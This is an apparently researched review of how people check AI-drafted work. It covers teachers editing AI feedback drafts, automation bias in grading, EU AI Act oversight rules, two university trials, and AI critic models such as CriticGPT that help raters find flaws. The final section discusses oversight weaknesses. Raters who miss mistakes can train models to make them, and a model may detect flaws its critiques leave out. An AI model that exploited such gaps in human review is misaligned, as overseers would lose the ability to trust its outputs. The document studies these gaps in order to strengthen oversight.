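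Tutoria handles short written answers, for example to a question about the periodic table. The teacher reads the answer and tags all or part of it as correct, partially correct or incorrect. A language model then drafts feedback from the question, the answer and the teacher's tag. The teacher can send the draft unchanged, edit it or replace it.

The teacher has therefore judged the answer before the machine writes anything. A draft can still be wrong, such as by explaining a chemical trend backwards, but the verdict it is supposed to convey comes from the teacher. The study mostly shows how teachers review a machine's wording and explanations. It provides much less evidence about how they would review a machine's grade, so the 77.8% figure should not be applied to tools that propose grades.

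The drafts came from controlled studies and ordinary classes in high school chemistry and in computer science. GPT-4 wrote the early ones and DeepSeek-V3 the later ones. Both models are well behind current ones, so the share of drafts that need changes may be different now.

### Who edited, and what they changed

Of the 117 teachers, 60 edited at least one draft and 57 never did. The median teacher changed fewer than 6% of drafts, the top quarter changed more than 33%, and the top tenth changed about two-thirds.

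Some of this spread is probably chance. Teachers reviewed 11.5 drafts on average, but the standard deviation was 39.6, so a few teachers must have reviewed very many and most only a handful. A teacher with five drafts and a 22.2% chance of editing each one would have a 29% chance of editing none. The busiest teachers also strongly influence the overall figure of 77.8%.

When teachers edited the AI drafts, they mostly shortened them, from an average of 48 words to 41. The drafts they left alone averaged 42 words. Similarly, some teaching assistants in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found AI feedback needlessly wordy when they wanted to hold back.

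Teachers also cut explanation. Borchers and colleagues sorted the messages into types, counting exact duplicates once. "Corrective" feedback tells students whether they are right, or gives the answer, with little explanation. "High-information" feedback adds explanations, strategies or prompts for further thought. Their counts imply that teachers edited about 28% of high-information drafts and 16% of corrective ones. Among the edited messages, the high-information share fell from 60% before editing to 48% after, a net change of about 21 messages out of 177. The shift is small, and the paper does not report how often its four coders agreed.

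A few edits changed more than style. One teacher replaced a message that congratulated the student with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." The model may not have followed the teacher's tag, or the teacher may have changed their mind. Another teacher kept the judgment that an answer was correct but added a warning about plagiarism. Like the teacher in Lowell, this one may have had information about the student that the model lacked.

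Borchers and colleagues then tried to predict from a draft's text alone whether a teacher would edit it. They tested their models on teachers whose drafts were not in the training data. The best model had an AUC of 0.75, meaning that it gives a random edited draft a higher risk than a random unedited one 75% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. The 95% interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the teachers, ran from 0.54 to 0.77, so the model may be barely better than guessing. The 0.75 is close to the top of that interval, which suggests that the result depends on a few teachers in the test group.

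The Tutoria study suggests that a better model could point teachers to the drafts most likely to need revision. But a model trained on teachers' edits learns what they change, which may not be what is wrong. If teachers trim long drafts and overlook false statements, the model will flag long drafts and miss false statements.

### Why a teacher might leave a draft alone

Borchers and colleagues warn that a teacher who accepts a draft does not necessarily agree with it. A teacher may send a draft unchanged because it is good, because time is short, because rewriting it is too much trouble, or because of automation bias.

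Teachers must have left many drafts unchanged because they agreed with them, since the drafts were short and followed a verdict the teacher had just given. But agreement is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If edits depended only on the quality of the drafts, teachers who received similar drafts should have edited at similar rates. Editing rates varied widely between teachers, and the text was a weak predictor of edits. Both findings suggest that personal habits matter a good deal, although the teachers also differed in their subjects, their students and the model they used.

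The study did not analyse how long teachers spent on each draft, so it cannot test for time pressure. Review times might not have helped much anyway. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of company emissions. They spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. However, workers who spent longest on the whole task did better after controlling for other differences between workers.

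The same experiment tested how the effort of correcting errors affects review. Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The workers who had to type missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the other group. Tutoria resembles the version with typing, since a teacher who dislikes a draft has to fix it. Deleting a sentence is one of the easiest fixes, which may be partly why teachers' edits made drafts shorter.

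To test for automation bias, researchers need to compare what teachers decide with the machine and without it. The Tutoria logs don't allow this comparison, but several experiments do.

### Graders who see the machine's answer

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, had 10 trainee teachers and 5 experienced ones score 50 English essays by Chinese high school students. The graders then saw the score from a language-model system, along with its confidence and an explanation, and could revise their own. The researchers compared all the scores with those that experienced teachers had originally given:

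| | QWK before seeing the machine's score | QWK after |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Machine alone | 0.73 | |

The trainees improved a lot but would have done even better by copying the machine's score every time, so they did not defer to it completely. The experienced teachers ended up doing better than the machine, but there were only five of them and their improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Nobody rescored the essays without the machine's help, so some of the improvement in both groups may have come from scoring the essays a second time.

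The experienced teachers' scores also moved closer together, which Xiao and colleagues count as a benefit. But people who have all seen the same suggestion will tend to agree whether or not the suggestion is right. They did not report how far scores moved towards the machine's, or what happened when the machine was wrong, and they list misleading suggestions as a subject for further work.

Another experiment, *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), did separate right suggestions from wrong ones. It asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning that it was specific and credited effort instead of talent. Participants judged 20 replies for each way of presenting the AI's advice, and the AI's label was right on 16 of them and wrong on 4. The table compares judgments made with no AI and with the AI's label alone. The paper does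 not give the figures in the top row, but they follow from the other two rows.

| Share of replies judged correctly | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Lay people, no AI | Lay people, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the AI was right | 75% | 79% | 78% | 87% |
| Where the AI was wrong | 48% | 34% | 46% | 25% |
| All replies | 70% | 70% | 71% | 74% |

Wrong labels from the AI affected accuracy more than right ones did. Among tutors, wrong labels lowered accuracy by 14 points, while right ones raised it by about 4. Right labels were four times as common, and only this kept the AI from lowering the tutors' accuracy overall. Both groups would have been more accurate, at 80%, if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

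The tutors resisted wrong labels better than the lay people did, but they also ignored more of the right ones. They were no more accurate than the lay people to begin with, so their resistance seems to reflect general reluctance to accept the labels more than skill at spotting errors. Their average age was 22, and veteran teachers might behave differently.

When the AI gave written reasons for its label, the tutors' error rate on the replies it had mislabeled rose from 66% to 75%. This is worrying for draft review, because a feedback draft consists largely of written reasons.

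Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, planted wrong grades to see whether teachers would correct them. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one piece of student work with five answers, a checklist showing which were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, for which the fair grade was 8, and others saw work with only one, for which it was 2. The researchers also told some teachers that the suggested grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI.

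| Suggested grade | Average distance from the fair grade: "colleague" | Average distance from the fair grade: "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI corrected it less than those who thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas et al. estimated the effect at 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the "colleague" label. They found no reliable difference when the suggestion was too lenient.

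The AI label therefore mattered less than the errors that remained under either label. Teachers had a checklist that practically gave them the correct grade, yet their grades were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average. The suggested 5 may have pulled their grades towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. But every teacher saw a suggested grade, so the experiment cannot separate anchoring from ordinary grading habits, such as reluctance to give a 2. Measuring anchoring directly would require another group of teachers to grade the same work without a suggestion.

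In Goulas and colleagues' data, teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations. This makes it hard to attribute the harsh-grade result mainly to teachers' belief in the AI's competence, as the researchers do. The teachers also gave those ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying what they had just done.

People can rely too little on an AI and still not check its work enough. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Similarly, a teacher who rewrites a third of all AI-written drafts may still be skimming the rest.

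### What an edit rate leaves out

Suppose a share $q$ of drafts contain a fault that a teacher ought to fix. The teacher edits a faulty draft with probability $c$, and we can assume that the edit fixes the fault. The teacher also edits a sound draft, as a matter of taste, with probability $s$. Then

$$\text{edit rate} = qc + (1-q)s$$

The logs give the edit rate, 22.2%, and nothing else in the equation. Very different situations would produce it:

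| | Faulty drafts ($q$) | Faulty drafts edited ($c$) | Sound drafts edited ($s$) | Edit rate | Faulty share of unchanged drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful teacher, good drafts | 10% | 100% | 13.6% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Distracted teacher, poor drafts | 40% | 40% | 10.3% | 22.2% | 31% |
| Teacher who edits only for taste | 20% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 20% |

A platform can measure the catch rate $c$ by planting errors in drafts, much as testing programmes mix already-scored essays with live ones. If it planted errors in 100 drafts and teachers fixed 60, the true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. The platform would have to intercept the other 40 drafts before they reached students, or use answers from a previous year's class.

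The planted errors need to resemble real ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers caught 82% of the errors that amounted to misprints and about 77% of those where the AI took a number from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. If a feedback platform planted only typing errors, the results would greatly overstate how well its teachers catch bad explanations.

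A blind comparison instead measures how far the draft changes what the teacher would have said. The platform could hold back the draft for a random selection of answers and have teachers write their own feedback. No two comments will match word for word, so the comparison has to be about substance. If teachers point out a missing step in 40% of answers without a draft but in only 15% with one, the draft is changing their feedback, though an expert would have to judge whether the change is for better or worse.

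Neither measurement shows why a teacher missed an error, but a platform could find out by changing one condition at a time. If teachers catch more planted errors when they can reject a draft with one click, the effort of rewriting was part of the problem. If they catch more when they have fewer drafts to review, they were short of time. If they still miss errors with few drafts and an easy way to reject them, automation bias becomes a more likely explanation, although they may not know the material well enough.

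For grades, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) suggests withholding the AI's decision until the end, so that it cannot anchor the person's judgment. Xiao and colleagues' graders worked in this order, and the Texas raters who read blind never see the engine's score. On Tutoria the teacher's tag comes before the AI's draft, so the draft can anchor the explanation but not the verdict. Judging first takes longer because the teacher has to read the answer properly before getting any help, and people usually buy the software to save time.

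### What EU law will ask of the overseer

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists evaluating learning outcomes in schools, universities and vocational training as a high-risk use of AI. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or override it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

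The rule does not apply yet. High-risk obligations for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament voted for the change by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. That includes Article 14, which is in section 2.

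Lewis Silkin points out that not every AI system used in education counts as high-risk. Software that proposes an exam grade would fairly clearly count. A tool like Tutoria is harder to classify because the teacher evaluates the answer and the model writes the comment, although Annex III also covers evaluations used to steer a student's learning.

Tutoria's teachers already have the power that Article 14 requires, since they can change or discard any draft. The 57 teachers who never did so may have checked their drafts carefully and found them good, or may have sent them without reading. Either would satisfy Article 14, which covers what overseers are able to do and sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch.

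It is also unclear whether knowing about automation bias protects people from it. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who were already sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did, but an on-screen warning might not produce the same scepticism. Goulas and colleagues found that teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology deferred most to harsh AI grades, although some of the differences between groups were too uncertain to rely on. Schools may well choose teachers like these to oversee an AI grader.

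## Two university trials: teaching assistants with AI drafts

Tutoria's logs record how often teachers changed AI drafts, but they can't show whether students got better feedback than their teachers would have written alone. Two randomised trials at American universities tested this more directly. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026), teaching assistants in an economics course at the University of Michigan received AI suggestions. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026), teaching assistants in a machine learning course received AI drafts. The Michigan assistants could see the model's verdict while forming their own, but the machine learning assistants saw none of the model's output until they had finished grading.

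### An earlier test with imperfect feedback

The Michigan team began with people who had already graded the essays. For *Exploring LLM-Generated Feedback for Economics Essays* (Lu, Mahesh and colleagues, 2025), five assistants graded as usual and then compared their comments with ones that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had written about the same essays. They thought aloud through 20 one-hour sessions. They liked the model's praise and its guiding questions, which they found hard to write under time pressure, and several realised that they had overlooked mistakes or parts of the rubric. They also found faults in the model's work:

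- It misjudged technical terms that the rubric did not define, such as the difference between "demand" and "quantity demanded".
- It rejected correct answers that used different words from the rubric.
- It accepted thin answers. One student correctly called a minimum wage binding, but the assistant also wanted an explanation of how binding and non-binding ones differ.
- It treated each rubric item separately and so missed deeper confusion. One student had not recognised any relationship between automation and labour, and the model merely suggested mentioning that they were substitutes.

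Almost all the assistants said they would read and judge the essay themselves before looking at the AI's feedback. But they were predicting their own behaviour, in paid sessions held solely to criticise the AI. Lu, Mahesh and colleagues did not measure how many of the model's errors the assistants caught, or whether they would still have caught them halfway through a pile of essays.

### FeedbackWriter, step by step

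The tool that came out of this work, FeedbackWriter, runs GPT-4o on each rubric item in turn, about 35 per essay. For each item, the assistant works through four steps:

1. *Highlighted sentences.* The model marks the sentences that bear on the item, so the assistant can go straight to the evidence. The assistant can also move the highlight. In the earlier study, one assistant worried about overlooking sentences that the model had not marked.
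2. *A rubric judgment.* A coloured checkbox shows whether the model considers the item met or missing. The assistant has to decide whether the evidence supports that verdict and can flip it with a click. Flipping it also switches the suggested comment between praise and criticism.
3. *A choice of drafts.* The assistant sees an AI comment about this particular essay beside a stock comment from the instructors. The assistant has to decide whether the item needs a comment and which draft fits, and can also request a new draft or write one.
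4. *An empty final box.* Students see only what the assistant puts in this box. Lu and colleagues left it empty to discourage assistants from relying too much on the AI.

If an assistant does nothing at the second step, the model's rubric judgment stays as it is, whereas at the fourth step no comment goes to the student unless the assistant acts. Assistants used the rubric judgments to work out scores, so inattention could affect a student's mark even though it could not cause a bad comment to be sent.

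### What the assistants kept and changed

The trial ran from January to April 2025 with 354 students and 11 assistants. Students wrote two essays, and for each they submitted a first draft, received feedback and handed in a revision. For the first essay, a randomly chosen group of assistants used FeedbackWriter, while the others used a similar screen with the same rubric and stock comments but no AI. The groups swapped for the second essay. Altogether the assistants graded 1,366 drafts, 703 of them with AI suggestions. On those 703, they did the following:

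| Action | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the model's rubric judgment | 21,523 | 88.7% of judgments |
| Flipped the judgment | 2,747 | 11.3% of judgments |
| Inserted an AI comment | 3,141 | 51.3% of comments sent |
| Inserted a stock comment | 1,348 | 22.0% of comments sent |
| Edited a comment after inserting it | 806 | 18% of inserted comments |
| Asked for a new AI comment | 230 | |
| Moved a highlight | 11 | |

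The 11.3% may be too high. The paper also gives the average number of flips per essay, and those averages imply about 2,000 flips in total, or 8%.

The AI drafted a comment for every rubric item, and the assistants inserted about one in eight. They may have read and rejected the rest or never read them, so the true dismissal rate can't be calculated. They left 82% of the inserted comments unchanged, much as Tutoria's teachers did with their drafts.

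When teaching assistants did edit the AI comments, they often added a hint or pointed to a passage. One student had called two milks "substitutes" where the rubric required "substitutes in consumption". The AI comment was too general to tell the student what was wrong, so the assistant added "What kind of substitutes are they?" Assistants also shortened comments. When a student had misunderstood a whole concept, they replaced several AI comments with one of their own.

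The trial allows a rough estimate of how many of the model's errors the assistants missed. An expert independently judged 2,100 rubric items in 60 essays and disagreed with the model on 15.4% of the items. If the model was wrong equally often in the essays that the assistants reviewed, and every flip fixed an error, the assistants still missed about a quarter of the errors. With the lower flip rate, they missed nearly half. The expert will sometimes have been wrong too, which would make the assistants look worse than they were. But some flips probably replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one, which would make them look better.

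### Better revisions, same test scores

When teaching assistants had AI suggestions, their students' scores rose by an average of 23 percentage points from first draft to revision, compared with 17 points under human-only feedback. After adjusting for first-draft quality and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimated the benefit at 5 points, or about two extra rubric items, and reported an effect size of 0.50 standard deviations. They equate this with moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile.

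That comparison probably overstates the gain. Revised drafts had a standard deviation of 17 points, so a 5-point gain is about 0.3 standard deviations and would take a median student to about the 62nd percentile. The 0.50 seems to be based on a narrower measure of spread, perhaps what remained after the statistical adjustments. The result is also less certain than you would expect with 354 students, because the researchers randomised the 11 assistants with their class sections instead of individual students. Swapping the groups helps, since every assistant worked under both conditions.

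A bigger concern is that GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same procedure that produced the suggestions. Suppose the model wrongly marks essays down for lacking a particular phrase. Its comment prompts the student to add the phrase, and the model then gives the revision a higher score although the essay is no better. The expert's 60 essays show that the model's scores were reasonable overall, but not whether its errors favoured students who had received its advice. Having experts score revisions from both groups, without knowing which group each came from, would settle this.

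Hand-marked quizzes avoided the problem and showed no benefit. Students could take each quiz for extra credit the day after their revisions were due, and the markers did not know which kind of feedback each student had received. The raw averages were 59% with AI suggestions and 56% without, but the second quiz was much harder and made up a larger share of the human-only group's results, which is enough to explain the gap. After adjustment, students in the AI group scored 0.7 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The adjustment held revision quality constant, which could hide learning that came from revising better, but by the paper's estimates that effect was less than half a point.

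Lu and colleagues suggest that one revision gives students too little practice with each concept to affect a test. That is plausible, and it means the trial supports only a claim about revisions. The university's own article, *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* (Michigan Engineering), goes further, saying such a tool can improve "learning outcomes".

Revisions were also about half a percentage point better for each additional critical AI comment that assistants inserted. Lu and colleagues randomised access to the suggestions, but the assistants chose how many to use, so this association may have other causes. An essay with many easily fixed gaps would get more AI comments and also improve more. An assistant who spent longer on an essay might insert more AI comments and also write better ones. The researchers adjusted for first-draft quality and for lasting differences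 between students and between assistants, but the number of easily fixed gaps and the time an assistant spends can still vary from one essay to the next. Testing the effect of adoption itself would require randomising how many suggestions assistants saw.

### What the human added

The Michigan trial measured what AI added to teaching assistants' work by comparing assistants who used it with assistants who worked alone. No group of students received AI feedback without review, so the trial could not measure what the assistants added to the AI's work. It therefore did not test the claim in Michigan Engineering's title that AI can't replace instructors.

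This gap matters because reviewing did not save time. Assistants spent about as long on each essay with FeedbackWriter as without it, though they wrote an average of 286 words instead of 157. If unreviewed feedback had produced equally good revisions, the course could have had the same benefit with almost no labour.

Lu and colleagues argue that review was worthwhile because assistants flipped judgments, chose stock comments and edited drafts. This shows that assistants changed the feedback, but not that the changes helped students. The assistants' largest contribution may have been choosing which comments to send. Without that selection, FeedbackWriter would have sent each student about 35 comments. Assistants sent an average of 10.5 on first drafts of the first essay and 15.1 on the second. A developer could also program a model to select comments, so a fair AI-only comparison group would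 need a system designed to send feedback directly to students.

### Drafts that appear after grading

In the machine learning course, assistants had to grade every answer, but written feedback was optional and had always been rare. Mahinpei and colleagues wanted to know whether AI drafts would lead assistants to give more of it. They built a browser extension in which an assistant graded an answer, clicked "Done Grading", and then saw either a draft from o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, or a message that no draft was available. The course instructors had asked for grading to come first because they worried that assistants would rely too heavily on the AI.

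The study had a stronger design than Michigan's. It covered 11 assistants, 88 students and 2,828 answers from autumn 2025. For each homework, the researchers randomly split the students into two groups and alternated which group's answers came with drafts from one question to the next. A single assistant graded all the answers to a given question, so differences in strictness between graders could not affect the comparison.

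Drafts raised the share of answers that received feedback by 10.8 percentage points, from about 22% to about 33%. The increase was larger where feedback was most useful:

| | Received feedback, no draft | Received feedback, with draft |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with mistakes | 65% | 84% |
| Answers without mistakes | 10% | 17% |

Part of the effect may have come from the message announcing a draft, which could have worked as a reminder. The study did not test whether a plain reminder or a generic template would have done as well. But the measured effect could also be too small, because some assistants saved good drafts and reused them on other answers, possibly including answers in the comparison group.

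The extra feedback was at least as good as the usual feedback. Three course experts compared 105 pairs of comments on answers with equal scores, without knowing which comment came from the AI condition. They preferred the comment from the AI condition in 65 pairs and the other comment in 4, and had no preference in 36. Most preferences were mild, and the usual reason was that the comment was more specific. Students rated the two kinds almost identically, at 3.48 and 3.47 out of 5. The study did not measure learning.

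The experts reported no hallucinations or other problems in any of the comments. This is encouraging about the feedback students received, but the assistants' checking may not be the reason, since nobody measured how many of the original drafts contained errors. The researchers have many of the drafts and the corresponding comments that assistants sent, so experts could rate both versions to find out what the editing contributed.

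As at Michigan, the drafts did not save time. They added an average of about 10.5 seconds per answer to the feedback stage, including answers on which the teaching assistant wrote nothing. For every 100 answers, that is nearly 18 minutes of extra work for about 11 more comments, or roughly a minute and a half per additional comment.

Assistants also got tired of the drafts. When an answer had a draft, they used it in 60% of the comments they sent on the first homework and 78% on the second, but 34% on the fourth. They also gave less feedback overall as the term went on, with or without drafts. One assistant admitted to no longer reading the drafts near the end of term. Because a draft went out only if an assistant used it, students would have received fewer comments on the questions that assistant graded. If drafts had gone out unless someone stopped them, students would have received AI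 feedback that the assistant hadn't read.

Graduate assistants used the drafts more often than undergraduate assistants did (in 82% of their comments, compared with 41%) but rated them as less useful (2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3).

### Designing the review

Neither trial varied its own interface, so neither shows how much any single feature mattered. The trials do make clearer what each design choice requires the reviewer to do.

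| | FeedbackWriter | Machine learning course |
|---|---|---|
| When the person judges | With the model's verdict on the screen | Before any AI output appears |
| What happens if the person does nothing | The model's verdict stands and no comment goes out | The person's grade stands and no comment goes out |
| How to reject a draft | Ignore it, or insert the stock comment | Ignore it |

**Order of judgment.** The Michigan assistants said in interviews that they made up their own minds before consulting the AI, but FeedbackWriter did not require this. An assistant who kept the AI's verdict may have agreed with it independently or been anchored by it. In the machine learning course, assistants graded each answer before seeing the AI draft, so the draft could serve as a check on their grading. After seeing it, they said they would have given a lower grade on 3.9% of answers, and several described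 going back and finding a mistake they had missed. Nobody checked whether the lower grades would have been right. As with Tutoria's drafts, a blind comparison would help separate agreement from anchoring. FeedbackWriter could hide the model's verdict on a random sample of rubric items until the assistant had entered their own.

Leaving the comment box empty by default makes sense because a missing comment usually does less harm than a false one. Leaving every rubric judgment blank would be harder, since teaching assistants would have to fill in all of them. A compromise would be to leave blank only the items on which assistants and the model often disagree. Lu and colleagues found that assistants almost never overrode the model on some items and often did so on others, and they suggest displaying these rates to help assistants decide where to spend their time. But a low override rate may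 only mean that nobody is checking, and displaying it would discourage checking even more.

**Rubric detail.** The Michigan team rewrote its rubric because the model lacked knowledge that assistants had picked up in class. For example, "Perform a thorough welfare analysis" became an instruction to explain why deadweight loss (the value that a market wastes) exists and to mention that it was large. On first drafts, assistants flipped an average of 4.7 judgments per essay for the first assignment and 0.7 for the second, which the researchers attribute to clearer rubrics. However, the groups had swapped, so both the assistants and the assignment were different, and the second group may have been less inclined to flip judgments. Comparing the model with the expert on each assignment separately would help distinguish these explanations.

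A detailed rubric makes the model's judgments easier to check, but it also narrows what the reviewer looks for. Some assistants in the earlier study noticed that an essay can meet every rubric item and still be confused. FeedbackWriter let teaching assistants add comments outside the rubric, and they added just over one per essay on average.

**Effort needed to reject a draft.** In both systems, assistants could reject a draft by doing nothing, which takes less effort than the typing that made Beck and colleagues' workers miss more errors. Flipping a verdict took one click. Assistants mainly corrected what affected the student's score or comments. They moved only 11 highlights because highlights affected neither, so the low number is not evidence that the highlighting was nearly perfect. They also rarely asked for a new draft, because typing a correction was easier than assessing another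 attempt.

To reject a wrong verdict, assistants also had to notice the error, which was easier when the model had wrongly marked an item as missing. They looked for the item in the essay and could find it if it was there. They had less reason to check items the model marked as met. Several therefore preferred a model that was too strict, and Lu and colleagues recommend erring toward strictness. A stricter model raises more false alarms for people to dismiss, a trade-off that also arises with critic models.

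## AI critics that help people review AI output

In the Michigan trial, a language model commented on student essays and a teaching assistant decided which comments to use. AI developers have tried much the same arrangement for reviewing another model's answers. A critic model lists the problems it finds in an answer, and a person reads the list while judging how good the answer is.

These judgements matter because developers train models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they preferred. If raters keep overlooking a certain mistake, the model can learn to make it. Critics should help if checking a specific criticism is easier than finding the flaw unaided. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes critiques as one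 way to help raters. It also warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI.

### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI researchers trained a model on human examples to write and criticise summaries. They then asked people to find as many faults as they could in a set of summaries. Some reviewers also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt with a click and then edit.

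Writers made some summaries misleading on purpose and recorded the flaw in each. Reviewers found these planted flaws 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the critiques probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The extra criticisms were about as sound as those reviewers wrote without help. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of unassisted ones. Reviewers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, much like the Michigan assistants, who edited 18% of inserted comments.

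Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can put into words all the flaws it can detect. They compared two ways of picking the better of two summaries. One chose the summary that the model rated less likely to be flawed. The other had the same model write a critique of each summary, and chose the summary whose critique a person considered less serious. Using the model's ratings picked better summaries, and this advantage did not shrink in larger models.

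The model therefore had some information about quality that its critiques left out. If it can detect a flaw but not explain it, a person who relies on its critiques won't learn of it. But the researchers also suggest a less worrying explanation. The model may be responding to a writing style common in poor summaries, without identifying any particular flaw. Results on artificial tasks were mixed. Choosing by critique worked better on addition problems and reading-comprehension questions.

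### Planting bugs to train a critic

Code is harder to check than a summary. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family to criticise Python code written by ChatGPT. They called it CriticGPT. Most of its training data came from code that contractors had deliberately damaged:

1. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code and described it as if they had found it in a review.
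2. The contractor ran an existing critic on the code to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
3. The same contractor compared three model-written critiques with their own description. They rated each for whether it mentioned the bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it included nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall.
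4. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the overall ratings. Reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Raters often disagree about which critique of a piece of code is best when nobody knows what is wrong with the code. They agreed more when they had a known bug to look for. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, although GPT-4 was the only grader in that comparison.

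CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that contractors had rarely planted. A model trained on teachers' edits to feedback drafts would have a similar weakness.

### People, critic and team

To compare CriticGPT with people, McAleese and colleagues hired contractors from the pool that supplied ratings for training ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per review and could run the code. Some worked with CriticGPT, whose comments were already in the response box when they started. Other contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written each one.

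On planted bugs, CriticGPT caught many more than the contractors did, and raters preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Even ordinary ChatGPT caught more planted bugs than the contractors. The researchers tested the human-critic teams on natural bugs, meaning ChatGPT's own mistakes that an earlier rater had already caught:

| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of serious problems | Nitpicks and invented problems | Preferred to a critique by a person alone |
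|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest | |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most | 63% |
| Person with CriticGPT | No higher than CriticGPT alone | In between | 60% |

If the critiques had been equally good, the figures in the last column would be about 50%. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The 60% refers to raters' preferences between critiques, so it does not mean that assisted people found 60% more bugs or judged the code more accurately.

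In the teams, people mostly filtered the critic's comments, keeping them unchanged or deleting them, and less often added their own. This reduced the number of false claims without improving coverage.

CriticGPT may have outperformed people working alone partly because the people put in less effort. McAleese and colleagues thought the gap arose mainly because contractors wrote shorter reviews, and less because they had limited knowledge of particular Python libraries or because the bugs were difficult. Contractors told to list more problems might have caught more of them, though probably with more false alarms. The counts of invented problems are also uncertain because the raters came from the same pool as the contractors and could have accepted a false claim about a library they did not know.

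A smaller experiment tested more directly whether critiques improve people's decisions. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming-competition problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the critic missed the bugs because it had only one attempt at each solution, whereas they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart.

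CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reread the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless. CriticGPT may have picked out worse answers, its critiques may have persuaded people to rate answers lower, or both. Having people reread the flagged answers without the critiques would separate these effects.

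### Thoroughness and false alarms

A critic can usually catch more bugs by making more claims, but more of its claims will then be false or trivial. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opened files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so files in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT flagged this security hole, but it also flagged that the function could only read files, although the task didn't require it to write them.

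McAleese and colleagues used a search procedure to control this trade-off. For each piece of code, the critic wrote 28 candidate critiques, and the program chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

A higher $\lambda$ favours longer critiques. The researchers tried settings that produced an average of two to five criticised passages. Human-critic teams covered more of the serious problems than the critic alone did at any of these settings, for a given rate of false claims. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

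OpenAI later built a different critic for everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT was not suitable for deployment. The newer reviewer can read a project's whole codebase and run the code. OpenAI wants it to make a comment only when the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost:

$$P(\text{correct})\times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect})\times C_{\text{false alarm}} > 0$$

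Suppose fixing a bug early saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. If fixing a style problem saves only 5 minutes, a comment about it is not worth making even if it is certain to be correct.

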